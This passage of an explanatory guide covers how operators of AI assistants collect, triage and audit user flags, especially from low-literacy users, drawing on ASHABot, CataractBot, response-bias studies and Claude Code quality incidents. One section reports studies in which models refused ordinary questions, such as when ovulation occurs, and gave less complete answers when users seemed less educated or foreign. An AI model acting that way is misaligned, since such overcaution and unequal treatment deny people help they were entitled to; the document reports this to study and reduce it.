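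Helpers also complicate escalation, because the person affected by an answer may not be the one using the bot. One ASHA showed the bot's answer to two women who feared that a contraceptive injection would make them infertile, and both came for the injection the next morning. The answer was correct, but if it had been wrong, the women would have had no button to press to escalate it. Two nurses who were neighbours answered questions on each other's phones, so the account holder wasn't always the person writing.

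A person who helps someone use an assistant may also be better able to report problems with its answers. When Ramjee and colleagues were designing CataractBot, a chatbot for eye patients that has doctors check its answers, a doctor estimated that patients ask "hardly 10%" of questions and their relatives ask the rest. Relatives are often younger and better educated, and they can read a screen when the patient has just had eye surgery. But a relative who reads an answer aloud may not know that the patient misheard the number of drops.

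### Politeness towards the provider

Users who do see a fault may prefer not to mention it. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured this reluctance in *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*. They interviewed 250 auto-rickshaw drivers and 200 students at an elite science institute, all men in Bangalore. Each man watched the same music clip on two identical phones and said which looked better, or whether they looked the same.

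In the first experiment, the interviewer said that one of the two phones used her new video player. The phones were identical, but 103 of the 200 men preferred hers, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. The ratio was most lopsided when a foreign interviewer spoke to drivers through a translator, with 35 choosing her phone and 7 choosing the other.

For the second experiment, the researchers made one clip visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. The next table shows how many of the 50 men in each row preferred that clip.

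| Participants and interviewer | Preferred the worse clip | Preferred the better clip | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, interviewer linked to neither clip | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer linked to the worse clip | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers, foreign interviewer linked to the worse clip | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students, interviewer linked to neither clip | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students, foreign interviewer linked to the worse clip | 10 | 38 | 2 |

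The drivers could see the difference, since 38 of 50 chose the better clip when the interviewer had no stake in it. Only 19 chose it when the foreign interviewer presented the worse clip as her own work.

Men who had watched two identical clips praised the interviewer's for its smoother colours or better frame rate. Dell and colleagues suspect that many participants believed what they said and were not just being polite. If they were sincere, an anonymous button would not be enough to fix the problem, because trust in the provider had already affected what they noticed.

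The experiment provides little evidence about literacy itself, because most rickshaw drivers in Bangalore have some high-school education and the students were biased too, though less so. It also can't separate the effect of the foreign interviewer's status from that of the translator's presence. The difference between the two interviewers was only just statistically significant in the second experiment and not significant in the first. All the participants were men and both interviewers were women. Dell and colleagues also note that people elsewhere may treat outsiders with suspicion rather than deference.

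Experience with technology doesn't seem to prevent such bias. *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026) found that calling a mouse or keyboard "new" changed people's preferences more than their performance, even among those most comfortable with technology.

Users may be less likely to answer out of courtesy when they press a button alone than when an interviewer is present. The effect is likely to be stronger where a nurse or charity worker has introduced the assistant in person. ASHABot attached the question "Is this answer helpful?" to a fifth of its answers, and 95.7% of the replies were "Yes". The charity behind the bot had also given the ASHAs their phones and was paying for their mobile data. An operator can't tell from such a figure how many of the positive replies were given out of courtesy.

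### Whether these users get worse answers

Research since 2024 mostly suggests that AI assistants fail users with low literacy more often than other users, so it matters more when these users don't escalate. The size and type of the gap depend on the model and on how the researchers represented the users.

The largest effects come from older models. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus answered 95.6% of school science questions correctly without a biography, 91.7% when the user was described as an American with little education, 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian and 69.3% for an Iranian with little education. Little schooling and foreign origin together therefore reduced its accuracy far more than either did alone. GPT-4 scored between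 95% and 97% in every case.

Claude lost some marks by refusing to answer. Across both question sets in the main experiment, it declined 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. It wouldn't tell one such user when ovulation usually occurs. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. One biography introduced a man from a small Russian village with the words "book learning not my strong".

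Akpinar, Lee and colleagues' *Who's Asking?* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3 answered 41% of biomedical questions correctly for people described as advanced readers and 31% for people described as beginners. The gap narrowed in the later Claude Sonnet 3.5, which scored 52% and 51%. The descriptions mixed reading level with age and occupation, with a typical beginner described as "a young student".

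Users rarely state how much schooling they have and are more likely to reveal it through their writing, so several studies have varied the wording of questions instead. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports lower average accuracy for questions in non-standard English. On one broad exam, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points, with Singaporean and African American English affected most. This range overstates the drop because it covers only questions the models had answered correctly in standard English, so rewording could lower accuracy but not raise it. Some of the models were also very small, and dialect is not a sign of low literacy.

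Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied fluency by having a language model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying quality. They then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 models with downloadable weights. A one-point improvement in an aspect of the English, on a four-point scale, was associated with answers 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 points for a model ten times larger. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did copy weak organisation and a limited vocabulary. Part of the effect may be because the less fluent versions were vaguer and gave the models less information.

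Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, come closest to isolating literacy. They wrote each of 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese, formally and colloquially, and with and without signs of low health literacy, such as non-technical words and loose structure. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered all the variants. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But the models consistently left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps when the question showed signs of low health literacy. Which language got worse answers depended on the model.

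Users with low literacy may need simpler answers. Xu and colleagues marked answers down for missing content, such as when to see a doctor, not for plain wording, and users rarely notice omissions. If users with low literacy also have fewer ways to check an answer and are more reluctant to criticise it, they will flag the fewest failures even though they encounter the most.

Operators can reduce the gap directly. Akpinar and colleagues told models in one short instruction that they were objective question-answering assistants. On one set of factual questions, an irrelevant description of the user changed Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy by 22% without the instruction and by 0.3% with it. Xu and colleagues instructed models to keep the medical content the same and adapt only the wording. This helped most of the models, though the largest improvement was about 8%.

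An operator that serves people in languages other than English will usually have to run its own tests. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025) cites a review of 519 evaluations of language models for health, 95% of which were in English.

### Having experts check every answer

Another approach is to have experts review answers without waiting for users to ask. CataractBot does this by sending every answer about surgery or hospital arrangements to a doctor or patient coordinator. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee et al., 2024) reports on 24 weeks of use at an eye hospital in Bangalore, during which 318 patients and relatives sent 1,992 messages. Users got an answer, marked as unverified, in about nine seconds. An expert then pressed "Yes" if it was accurate and complete. Otherwise, the expert pressed "No" and typed a correction, which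 the bot used to write a new answer.

Doctors rated 84.52% of the medical answers accurate and complete. For logistical questions, such as when to arrive for surgery, the figure was 69.46%. A senior surgeon chose which corrections to add to the bot's source material. Experts accepted 65.60% of all answers as accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.62% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues report this gain of 19.02 percentage points as 19.02%. The corrections are the most likely cause, but there was no comparison group, and the mix of questions may also have changed.

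Answers that experts marked as not "accurate and complete" weren't always wrong. Of the 319 they rejected, 45% were versions of "I don't know". Others reflected disagreements between doctors. For example, one doctor approved the advice to wait 10 days before washing one's hair, another changed it to two weeks, and the bot ended up giving both answers.

That leaves about 174 rejected answers in which the bot had told the user something substantive, or roughly one in ten of all answers sent for checking. These are the failures that a user with low literacy would be least likely to flag, and the experts found them without any action by the user.

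The workload was manageable because the service was small. Seven experts received 1,797 answers to check, about 75 a week. Verification took 2 hours and 40 minutes on average, so a patient could act on a bad answer before the correction arrived. Experts left about 1% of medical questions unchecked, compared with 25% of logistical ones, many of them repeated questions from the day before surgery. Sachdeva and colleagues think experts had little incentive to answer questions about one patient's schedule, because the reply couldn't go into the source material and save them work later.

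The CataractBot study also provides limited evidence about users with low literacy, because only 28 of the 202 users who reported their education had a tenth-grade education or less, and 84% of all users chose English. Users with a twelfth-grade education or less asked an average of 4.3 questions, compared with 6.2 among graduates, a difference just short of statistical significance. The bot answered "I don't know" to 27% of spoken questions and 19% of questions in Indian languages, compared with 9% of medical questions overall.

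Another 232 people signed up and never sent a message. Some may have had no questions, and others may not have understood how to use the bot. Checking every answer can't help people who don't ask. It also can't show whether a patient understood a correct answer, because the doctor sees only the text.

### Sending only unanswered questions to nurses

ASHABot uses the same software as CataractBot, but its designers didn't want to burden already overworked nurses. The bot therefore relies on model-triggered escalation, sending nurses only the questions it finds no answer to in its source material.

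Because the nurses have only 18 months of training, the bot asks several of them, waits for at least three relevant replies and uses a language model to find the most common answer. If there are too few replies or a tie, it asks more nurses. It then sends the agreed answer to the ASHA. Doctors decide whether to add the new information to the source material.

In practice, the nurses reached a consensus on only 19 of the 264 questions the bot forwarded. Those answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHAs had usually asked someone else or stopped looking. The bot sent the nurses 6,915 requests to take a question. They accepted 1,491 and sent 788 replies.

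Most nurses saw no reason to do extra unpaid work, and some found the questions too basic. Others had no way to ask for missing details, such as whether a question about a dose concerned the mother or the newborn. Status affected the nurses as well as the ASHAs. Most would rather ignore a question than reply "I don't know" because, as one said, "they will judge me". An operator that recruits reviewers from a hierarchy should let them say they don't know without their colleagues finding out.

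| | CataractBot | ASHABot |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to a person | Every medical or logistical answer | Questions the bot can't answer |
| Items sent | 1,797 answers | 264 questions |
| Share that got a human verdict or agreed answer | About 92% | 7% |
| Average delay | 2 hours 40 minutes | 59 hours |
| Main gaps | Questions nobody asks, correct answers that users misunderstand | The same gaps, plus confident wrong answers |

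The last gap is the most serious. If CataractBot had forwarded only its "I don't know" replies, experts would never have seen 55% of the answers they rejected. In the ASHABot trial, researchers and charity staff gave some protection by monitoring conversations throughout, but a larger service could not monitor every answer. Asking for three nurses made each answer safer but left most questions without an answer. A single trained person on duty would probably have served the ASHAs better.

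An operator with a limited budget could combine the two designs. It could have experts check every answer about medicines or doses, forward unanswered questions to a named person, and keep a flag button for everything else.

### Practical measures

For people who can't read a menu, the assistant can ask aloud whether the answer was right, as TalkBack did, and accept a spoken complaint. Speech should be an option rather than the default, because its use varies: 27% of ASHAs' messages were recordings, but 5% of CataractBot users' messages were. People may not want to complain aloud where others can hear, and a few ASHAs avoided asking critical questions by voice after seeing the bot misrecognize their speech. The assistant should therefore read the complaint back before sending it. With the user's consent, the reviewer should also get the recording. When ASHABot's software transcribed the Hindi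 word for "weight" as the word for a devotional song, nurses understood the question by listening to the original.

Users tend to answer "Was this answer good?" with a polite "yes", so Dell and colleagues recommend asking for facts rather than opinions. After advice about a child's medicine, the assistant could ask "How many spoonfuls did you give this morning?" or "Did the clinic have the vaccine?" The evidence for this approach is indirect, because the experiment in Bangalore didn't test factual questions. It showed that people judge more accurately when the person asking has no visible stake in the answer. An operator should therefore avoid introducing the assistant as its own new product and then asking whether people like it.

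Follow-up calls can reach users who never found the button and reveal harm that appeared only later. During the ASHABot trial, a field worker phoned participants regularly, but he did so to solve problems and encourage them, so the trial doesn't show how many failures such calls reveal. Fifty ten-minute calls would take a little over eight hours, which is manageable for a monthly random sample. The caller should not be the person who promoted the assistant, and should ask to speak to the person the advice was for, who may not own the phone. For topics such as menstruation, users should be able to choose a female caller.

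Another option is teach-back, in which the user repeats the advice in her own words. It is meant for people who say they have understood when they haven't. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that explain hospital discharge instructions, includes simulated patients with low health literacy who nod to hide their confusion and respond much better to teach-back than to written instructions. The designers built in that behaviour, so it shows what they expect of patients, not whether teach-back works with a chatbot.

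Teach-back also misses the assistant's own mistakes. If the assistant gives the wrong dose, a user who repeats it perfectly will still take the wrong dose. Someone who knows the right answer has to review what the user said to catch the error. The request should also not feel like an exam, particularly for people who remember being scolded. Wording such as "Please tell me what you'll do, so I can check that I explained it properly" makes the assistant responsible for being clear.

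None of these measures will get every failure reported, so the operator should also include more of the answers given to these users in its random audits. Suppose these users receive 5% of all answers. A random sample of 1,000 answers would include about 50 of theirs, and if 10% of those were failures, the margin of error on that rate would be about 8 percentage points. With 400 of their answers in the sample, it would be about 3 points.

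The operator then has to weight the results by each group's share of all answers. If reviewers find failures in 10% of those 400 answers and in 5% of 600 from everyone else, pooling them gives a failure rate of 7%. But the first group receives only 5% of all answers, so the weighted estimate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 5%, or 5.25%.

The operator needs some sign of which users have low literacy so that it can choose whose answers to oversample. Asking people about their literacy is embarrassing and unreliable. The operator can instead draw extra samples from spoken questions, questions in minority languages, and users who joined through a particular clinic or charity. It can report each group separately, since none of them is the same as low literacy. It should keep the group labels in the audit records and out of the assistant's instructions, because some models have given worse answers when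 told that the user had little education.

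## Reviewing flagged answers

When a flag reaches the queue, the operator knows only that one user was dissatisfied with one answer. A reviewer has to find out whether the answer was a failure, how much harm it could do and what went wrong. Answering these questions in this order helps, because many flags need no further review after the first or second.

### The reviewer's decisions

The reviewer first checks that the flag is intelligible. If it is a blank recording or half a sentence, the review stops there, but the reviewer should record the flag as "unintelligible" rather than "rejected".

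Next, the reviewer works out which answer the complaint is about. A user may press the button under the latest answer because of a mistake three turns earlier. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), a study of complaints that people typed into chats, treats every complaint as a response to the latest answer and lists this among its limitations. Other flags are about the app rather than any answer.

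The reviewer then decides whether the answer was a failure or just not to this person's taste. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan. If she had already said she was vegan, the answer was a failure, even though the recipe would suit most people, because the assistant ignored what she had told it. If she mentioned it only afterwards, she was stating a preference. An assistant can also fail by not asking for a fact it needs, such as the patient's age before it recommends a dose of medicine. The reviewer therefore needs separate labels for answers that are wrong for anyone, answers that are wrong for this user, matters of taste, and "can't tell".

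Severity depends on what could happen to someone who followed the answer. A flag from a nurse who spots a tenfold dosing error is severe even though the nurse has come to no harm. NHS England takes the same view of near misses. According to its *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance*, when one incident suggests a new risk, clinicians search for similar incidents, including harmless ones, and concentrate on what could go wrong in future.

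Finding the cause of a wrong answer usually requires the system's logs. If the HR bot gives a wrong answer about adoption leave, the handbook may be out of date, the search may have returned the wrong page, the model may have misread the right page, or the policy may be unclear. Each needs a different fix, and only the last two might be apparent from the conversation and the handbook page.

The last decision is what to do about a confirmed failure. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) recommends storing, for each one, the question, its language and topic, the model and prompt versions, the automatic risk score, the human verdict, the repair, and whether later versions still pass the same question.

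### Who can judge what

Few people can make all of these decisions.

| Decision | Who can usually make it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the flag intelligible? | Anyone who speaks the user's language | The original message or recording |
| Which answer is it about? | A trained generalist | The whole conversation |
| Was the answer a failure? | A subject expert, sometimes with the user's help | The assistant's sources and the user's circumstances |
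| How severe is it? | A subject expert | A written scale |
| What caused it? | An engineer | Logs and version numbers |
| What should follow? | Whoever is responsible for the assistant or the policy | All of the above |

Experts matter most for the third decision. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which covers systems that answer questions from scientific papers, several experts worried that plausible but incorrect statements would mislead non-experts. But experts also miss some errors. Of the 49 kinds the researchers recorded, the experts and the system's developer both identified 20, the experts alone identified 15, and the developer alone identified 14.

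Reviewers also need an easy way to forward flags that someone else should judge. Sachdeva and colleagues describe how doctors checking CataractBot's answers could press "Send to Patient Coordinator" when they received a scheduling question by mistake. Without such a button, a reviewer has to guess or leave the flag unanswered.

### Flags that nobody has judged

Every flag should count as "unknown" until someone has judged it. If an operator clears a long queue by closing old flags in bulk, those flags will look like rejections in the statistics.

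Suppose users flag 1,200 answers in a month, and reviewers check 480 of them and confirm 280. If the operator counts the 720 unreviewed flags as dismissed, flag precision appears to be 23%. Leaving them out gives 58%, which is a fair estimate only if reviewers chose the 480 at random. If they began with the flags that looked most serious, precision could be anywhere between 23% and 83%. Counting unreviewed flags as dismissed also affects any model the operator later trains or tests on these records, because 720 answers that users complained about will carry the label "good".

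The same applies to flags that a reviewer has read but can't resolve. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of AI models as long-term personal assistants, had too little evidence to explain what went wrong in 412 of 1,936 cases. It puts these cases in a separate "insufficient evidence" category and counts them in every total, so the share of each known cause isn't inflated.

### What happened to 107 comments from clinicians

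Hyperscribe is an AI scribe that makes structured entries in the patient's record. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) analyses 107 comments that clinicians left about it between September and December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe.

The largest group, 42 comments, was about missing or incomplete entries, such as a treatment plan of one sentence. Twenty-two were about the controls, including complaints that clinicians couldn't stop a recording while it was paused. Eighteen complained of too much or too little detail, and eight said that Hyperscribe had attributed something to the wrong person. Twenty-six contained praise. Some comments belonged to more than one group.

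The team sorted the results of its investigations into six categories. The counts below are totals of the outcomes that Shah and colleagues list for each group of comments.

| Outcome | Meaning | Times listed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer education | The system worked as designed, but the clinician expected something else | 7 |
| Improvement made | Engineers changed a prompt or the code | 6 |
| Customization request | One organisation needed its own settings | 4 |
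| Feature request created | The request needed a new capability | 2 |
| Customer input requested | The complaint was too ambiguous to act on without asking the clinician | 0 |
| Investigation issue created | A complex problem needed longer research | 0 |

That makes only 19 outcomes, although 81 comments contained no praise. The distribution therefore gives little information about how the team resolved most complaints, and the remaining outcomes belong under "unknown".

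The categories are a good starting point for another operator, with two changes. First, the reviewer should record whether the answer failed separately from what the team did about it. "Customer education" describes only the team's response, and a note can be exactly what the designers intended and still be useless to the doctor. Second, the operator should record severity before looking for the cause. The example given for "investigation issue created" is one patient's data appearing in another's record for unknown reasons, which is too serious to wait for an explanation.

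Hyperscribe logs each stage of its work, from audio to transcript to instructions to entries in the record, which makes the causes of errors easier to find. After a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, a clinician complained that Hyperscribe had recorded them as the patient's own. Engineers traced the mistake to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote those instructions and switched to speech-recognition software that was better at telling speakers apart, and only two more comments about misattribution followed.

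Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. These are shares of all comments, so they could have shifted because satisfied clinicians wrote more often. In separate tests on 823 cases, four successive versions with different prompts and structures all had a median score of 83% to 84%. The score rose to about 95% when the team moved to newer underlying models. Fixes made in response to clinicians' comments may have solved particular problems, but most of the general improvement seems to have come from better models.

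### An experiment with deliberately broken answers

An operator with thousands of flags will want an AI model to sort them before anyone reads them. In an experiment published in September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested a skill close to the one this sorting requires.

The researchers took 500 hard questions about subjects such as software, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model made four altered versions of each answer by swapping cause and effect, removing a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing part of the logic. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts was changed to delete every account. People checked 64 of the 2,000 altered answers and judged 92% of that sample clearly wrong.

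A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised every broken answer twice, once with a simulated complaint that explained the fix and once without. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged whether each revision had solved the problem. The researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

| Answers and model | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback |
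|---|---|---|
| Broken answers, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Broken answers, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |

The paper's own tables give 49.2% and 80.8% for the small model on broken answers, and the breakdown by error type supports those figures. The gain exceeds 30 percentage points either way.

Complaints helped even when they contained little detail. Identifying the problem without giving the solution raised the repair rate by about 6 points for the large model and 17 for the small one. Saying only that the answer was wrong, which is all a bare flag conveys, raised it by about 3 and 10 points respectively.

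Many of the real complaints reflected personal preferences, so the researchers filtered them first. Gemini 3 Flash judged that addressing 47.9% of them would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, and the researchers used only those. A person who checked 165 of these verdicts found 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest. An operator shouldn't copy this filter unchanged, because its instructions also exclude complaints that depend on the user's own circumstances. It could discard a report that a dose was wrong for a patient with kidney disease.

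The researchers then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better, this time without showing it the complaint. In some cases, only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, so it was the right choice. In real conversations, Gemini chose that revision in 34% of 215 such cases for the large model and 54% of 274 for the small one. On the broken answers, it did so in 55% of such cases for the large model and 81% for the small one.

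A likely explanation is that a model struggles to recognise errors it couldn't have fixed by itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it had itself repaired the answer without the complaint, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed the complaint. Judges also seemed to favour better style over better content.

The figures for real conversations are shaky because they depend on Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments of which revisions solved the problem. In a human check of 63 cases, agreement with those judgments was weak, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). Kappa was 0.81 for the broken answers, so the 55% on the large model's revisions is more reliable, but it is still a poor result for choosing between a repaired answer and a faulty one.

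Using an AI filter for triage carries the risk that it may discard the flags the operator would learn most from. A user's complaint is most valuable when it points to an error the model can't detect unaided, but the filter is also more likely to reject that flag because it finds nothing wrong with the answer. The experiment didn't test this directly, because the judge chose between revisions without seeing the complaint. A filter that reads the user's reason should do better, but one that receives only a thumbs-down is in much the same position as the judge.

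### How noisy user complaints are

Liu and colleagues had taken a less favourable view of user feedback. They also used complaints from real chats, and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers, one after seeing the complaint and one from scratch. A reward model scored the answer based on the complaint higher only 19% of the time in one collection of chats and 9% in another.

They then trained two small models on the new answers. In three of four comparisons on a test of 80 short questions, training on answers that used the complaints gave better results than training on answers written from scratch. On longer and harder questions, it gave worse results in all four comparisons.

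Both studies found that automatic judges tend to prefer answers written without the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judges are at fault, and their broken answers support this, because the researchers knew what the error was in those answers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even when Liu and colleagues showed their reward model the complaint, it preferred the answer based on the complaint only 48% and 44% of the time.

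Some of the noise probably came from the choice of complaints. Liu and colleagues didn't remove personal preferences, which made up about half of the feedback in the later study. Their software for finding complaints was also unreliable. In fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. A flag button avoids this detection problem because the user has already marked the answer.

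The studies conflict more over training, where the evidence is incomplete. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to carry over to training but didn't test it. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to score their trained models, so the same bias may have affected their results. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues trained four small models on users' follow-up messages from 14,000 conversations, without sorting the messages into good and bad feedback. Most scores rose or stayed about the same, with small gains on an instruction-following test that software can mark without an AI judge. The clearest loss was on hard questions, where one model's score fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. Unsorted feedback can therefore be useful for training, at least with their method and a curated set of conversations.

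The disagreement matters less to a reviewer. Both studies give reasons to read a complaint alongside the answer it concerns, but no reason to assume the complaint is right.

### What an AI filter has to see

A filter can't detect that an answer contradicts a document unless it has access to that document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that received three passages about building costs and replied that it couldn't determine the cost of adding a second floor. An AI judge given only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When given the passages as well, it pointed out that one of them included a price range.

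Giving the judge the source helped more than paying for a better judge. On one collection of claims, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of at least ten scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it, where guessing would score 50%. Showing the judge only the most relevant 11% of the text preserved 98% of its ability to find errors. Asking it to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms. Kumar and colleagues work for an AI company, but they used public data in which other people had marked the errors.

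The filter should therefore get the user's reason, the earlier conversation and the passages the assistant used. It may still keep its initial leaning despite this context, as the AI judges in Alloula and colleagues' study usually did.

Filters are especially risky for urgent cases. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) reports that even the best models it tested were unreliable at recognising messages a clinician needed to see urgently. It recommends that people review every message the models disagree on, and every message labelled urgent even when the models agree.

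### A triage rule

If a channel receives only a few hundred flags a month, people should read them all. At six minutes each, 300 flags take 30 hours. If users were told that pressing the button would get them a person, they should get one regardless of how the filter classifies their flag.

For larger volumes, people should read every flag that might be severe and a random sample of the rest, including flags that the filter rejected. NHS England takes a similar approach. Its clinicians review about 32,000 records a year, including records of deaths and severe harm, as well as every report from patients and the public, whether or not anyone was harmed. They look at several thousand less serious records when following up a possible new risk.

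A flag should count as possibly severe if its topic is on a written list (such as medicines, self-harm or legal deadlines), the user mentions harm, or the filter rates it as severe. The filter can therefore add flags to this group but can't remove any.

The next table applies the rule to 1,200 flags. Reviewers read all 150 that might be severe. The filter has sorted the others into two groups, and reviewers also read 150 chosen at random from each.

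| Group | Flags | Read by people | Confirmed | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly severe | 150 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Filter expects a failure | 600 | 150 | 120 | 480 |
| Filter rejects the flag | 450 | 150 | 40 | 120 |
| Total | 1,200 | 450 | 260 | 700 |

This takes 45 hours instead of the 120 needed to read every flag. The estimated precision is 58% (700 out of 1,200). If the operator had trusted the filter's rejections, it would have missed about 120 valid flags and estimated precision at 48%. Each of the 750 unread flags remains "unknown", although the samples allow an estimate of how many are valid.

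Lawyers use similar checks when software decides which documents in a lawsuit they needn't read. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, advise mixing samples of accepted and rejected documents and hiding the earlier decisions from the reviewer, because knowing them influences the reviewer's judgment. They suggest sampling 400 of the documents chosen for disclosure and 1,600 of those the software excluded, where relevant documents should be much rarer.

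A low error rate among rejected flags can be misleading. If only 1% of flags are valid, a filter that rejects every flag is wrong 1% of the time but finds none of the valid ones. Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend comparing the number of valid items the filter missed with the number it found. In the table, the filter missed 120 of the 600 failures outside the severe group, or 20%.

Small samples also give little protection against rare but serious mistakes. If reviewers read 150 of the 450 rejected flags and found no severe failures, the full set could still contain up to about nine. The list of severe topics should therefore be broad, even if reviewers have to read many flags that turn out to be harmless.

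When reviewers find that the filter rejected a valid flag, they should record why. *PinSieve* (2026), a system that screens the quality of online content, sorts its misses by cause, including badly set score thresholds, content that the model misread, and unclear policies. An operator can lower a threshold in an afternoon, but if the filter missed a flag because the policy is ambiguous, someone has to rewrite the policy first.

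## Using flags to audit a deployed assistant

A reviewer who confirms a flag has found one bad answer. To judge the assistant as a whole, the operator also needs to know how many similar flags there are, which version gave the answers, and how many answers users didn't flag.

Anthropic struggled with this in spring 2026, when users of its programming assistant, Claude Code, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. On March 4, the company lowered how much the model reasoned by default before answering. On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. On April 16, the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code Claude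 wrote worse.

These changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. It had undone or fixed all three changes by April 20, and it says users made this possible by sending reports or posting reproducible examples. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes a similar episode in August and September 2025, when three infrastructure faults caused different symptoms on different platforms and internal checks missed them at first.

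### Turning flags into comparable counts

Recording the circumstances of each flag makes such faults easier to find. If users normally flag 1% of sessions, and a bug triples this rate in the tenth of sessions that people resume after a break, the overall flag rate rises only to 1.2%, which is easy to mistake for noise. But resumed sessions now account for 25% of flags, despite being only 10% of all sessions. An operator can see this only if the software records whether each session was resumed.

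Many reporting systems don't collect enough detail for such comparisons. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. Developers told the researchers that, to fix a problem, they need the model, its exact version, the product the person used, and the person's location. Most of the systems asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box. An operator's own flag button can record all of this, along with the version of the hidden instructions and any settings the user has changed.

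The operator then groups flags that describe similar problems. Software can sort the text, but a person should read some flags from each group to check that they belong together. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) automatically sorted social media posts about AI and found that certain complaints surged after product releases, including complaints about the privacy and security of AI agents. The method can pick up a problem as soon as people start writing about it, but not before.

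Auditors also need to compare complaint counts with usage. Dai, Raji and colleagues cite *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which found that Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Without usage data, nobody can say how common such use was or whether the release caused the growth. Similarly, *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults* (McCormick, 2026) explains that an analysis of vaccine reports in VAERS couldn't show whether any vaccine raises the risk of hepatitis, because the data don't include the number of doses.

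Without usage figures, the operator can still compare flags with each other. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* compared 9.8 million VAERS reports to find vaccines with unusually many reports of a rare nerve disorder. One of its measures divides the share of a vaccine's reports that mention the disorder by the same share for other vaccines. Similarly, if 12% of flags on Hindi answers concern wrong dates, compared with 3% of other flags, the ratio is 4. The operator then knows that wrong dates are unusually common among the Hindi flags, but not how often the Hindi answers are wrong.

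The researchers in that study chose their thresholds beforehand and counted only the 26 vaccines that exceeded the thresholds on all four of their measures. An operator should also decide in advance which counts will lead to which actions. Someone who searches through dozens of groups afterwards will nearly always find one with a striking number of flags, and a manager who dislikes a result can nearly always find a reason to wait for more data. A simple set of rules might look like this:

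| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Reviewers confirm one severe failure | An engineer investigates the same day |
| A new version's flag rate is at least 1.5 times the old one's after 20,000 answers from each | Pause the release and audit both versions |
| One group of users supplies far more than its share of flags | Audit that group's answers |
| The flag rate falls by a quarter within a month | Find out why before announcing an improvement |

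At a normal flag rate of 1%, the second rule requires about 300 flags on the new version compared with 200 on the old one, a gap that would very rarely occur by chance. A smaller operator would need to wait longer or accept more false alarms.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji and colleagues call a system of this kind aggregated individual reporting. It has three components:

- *Individual reporting*: people affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it.
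- *Aggregation for evaluation*: an administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves.
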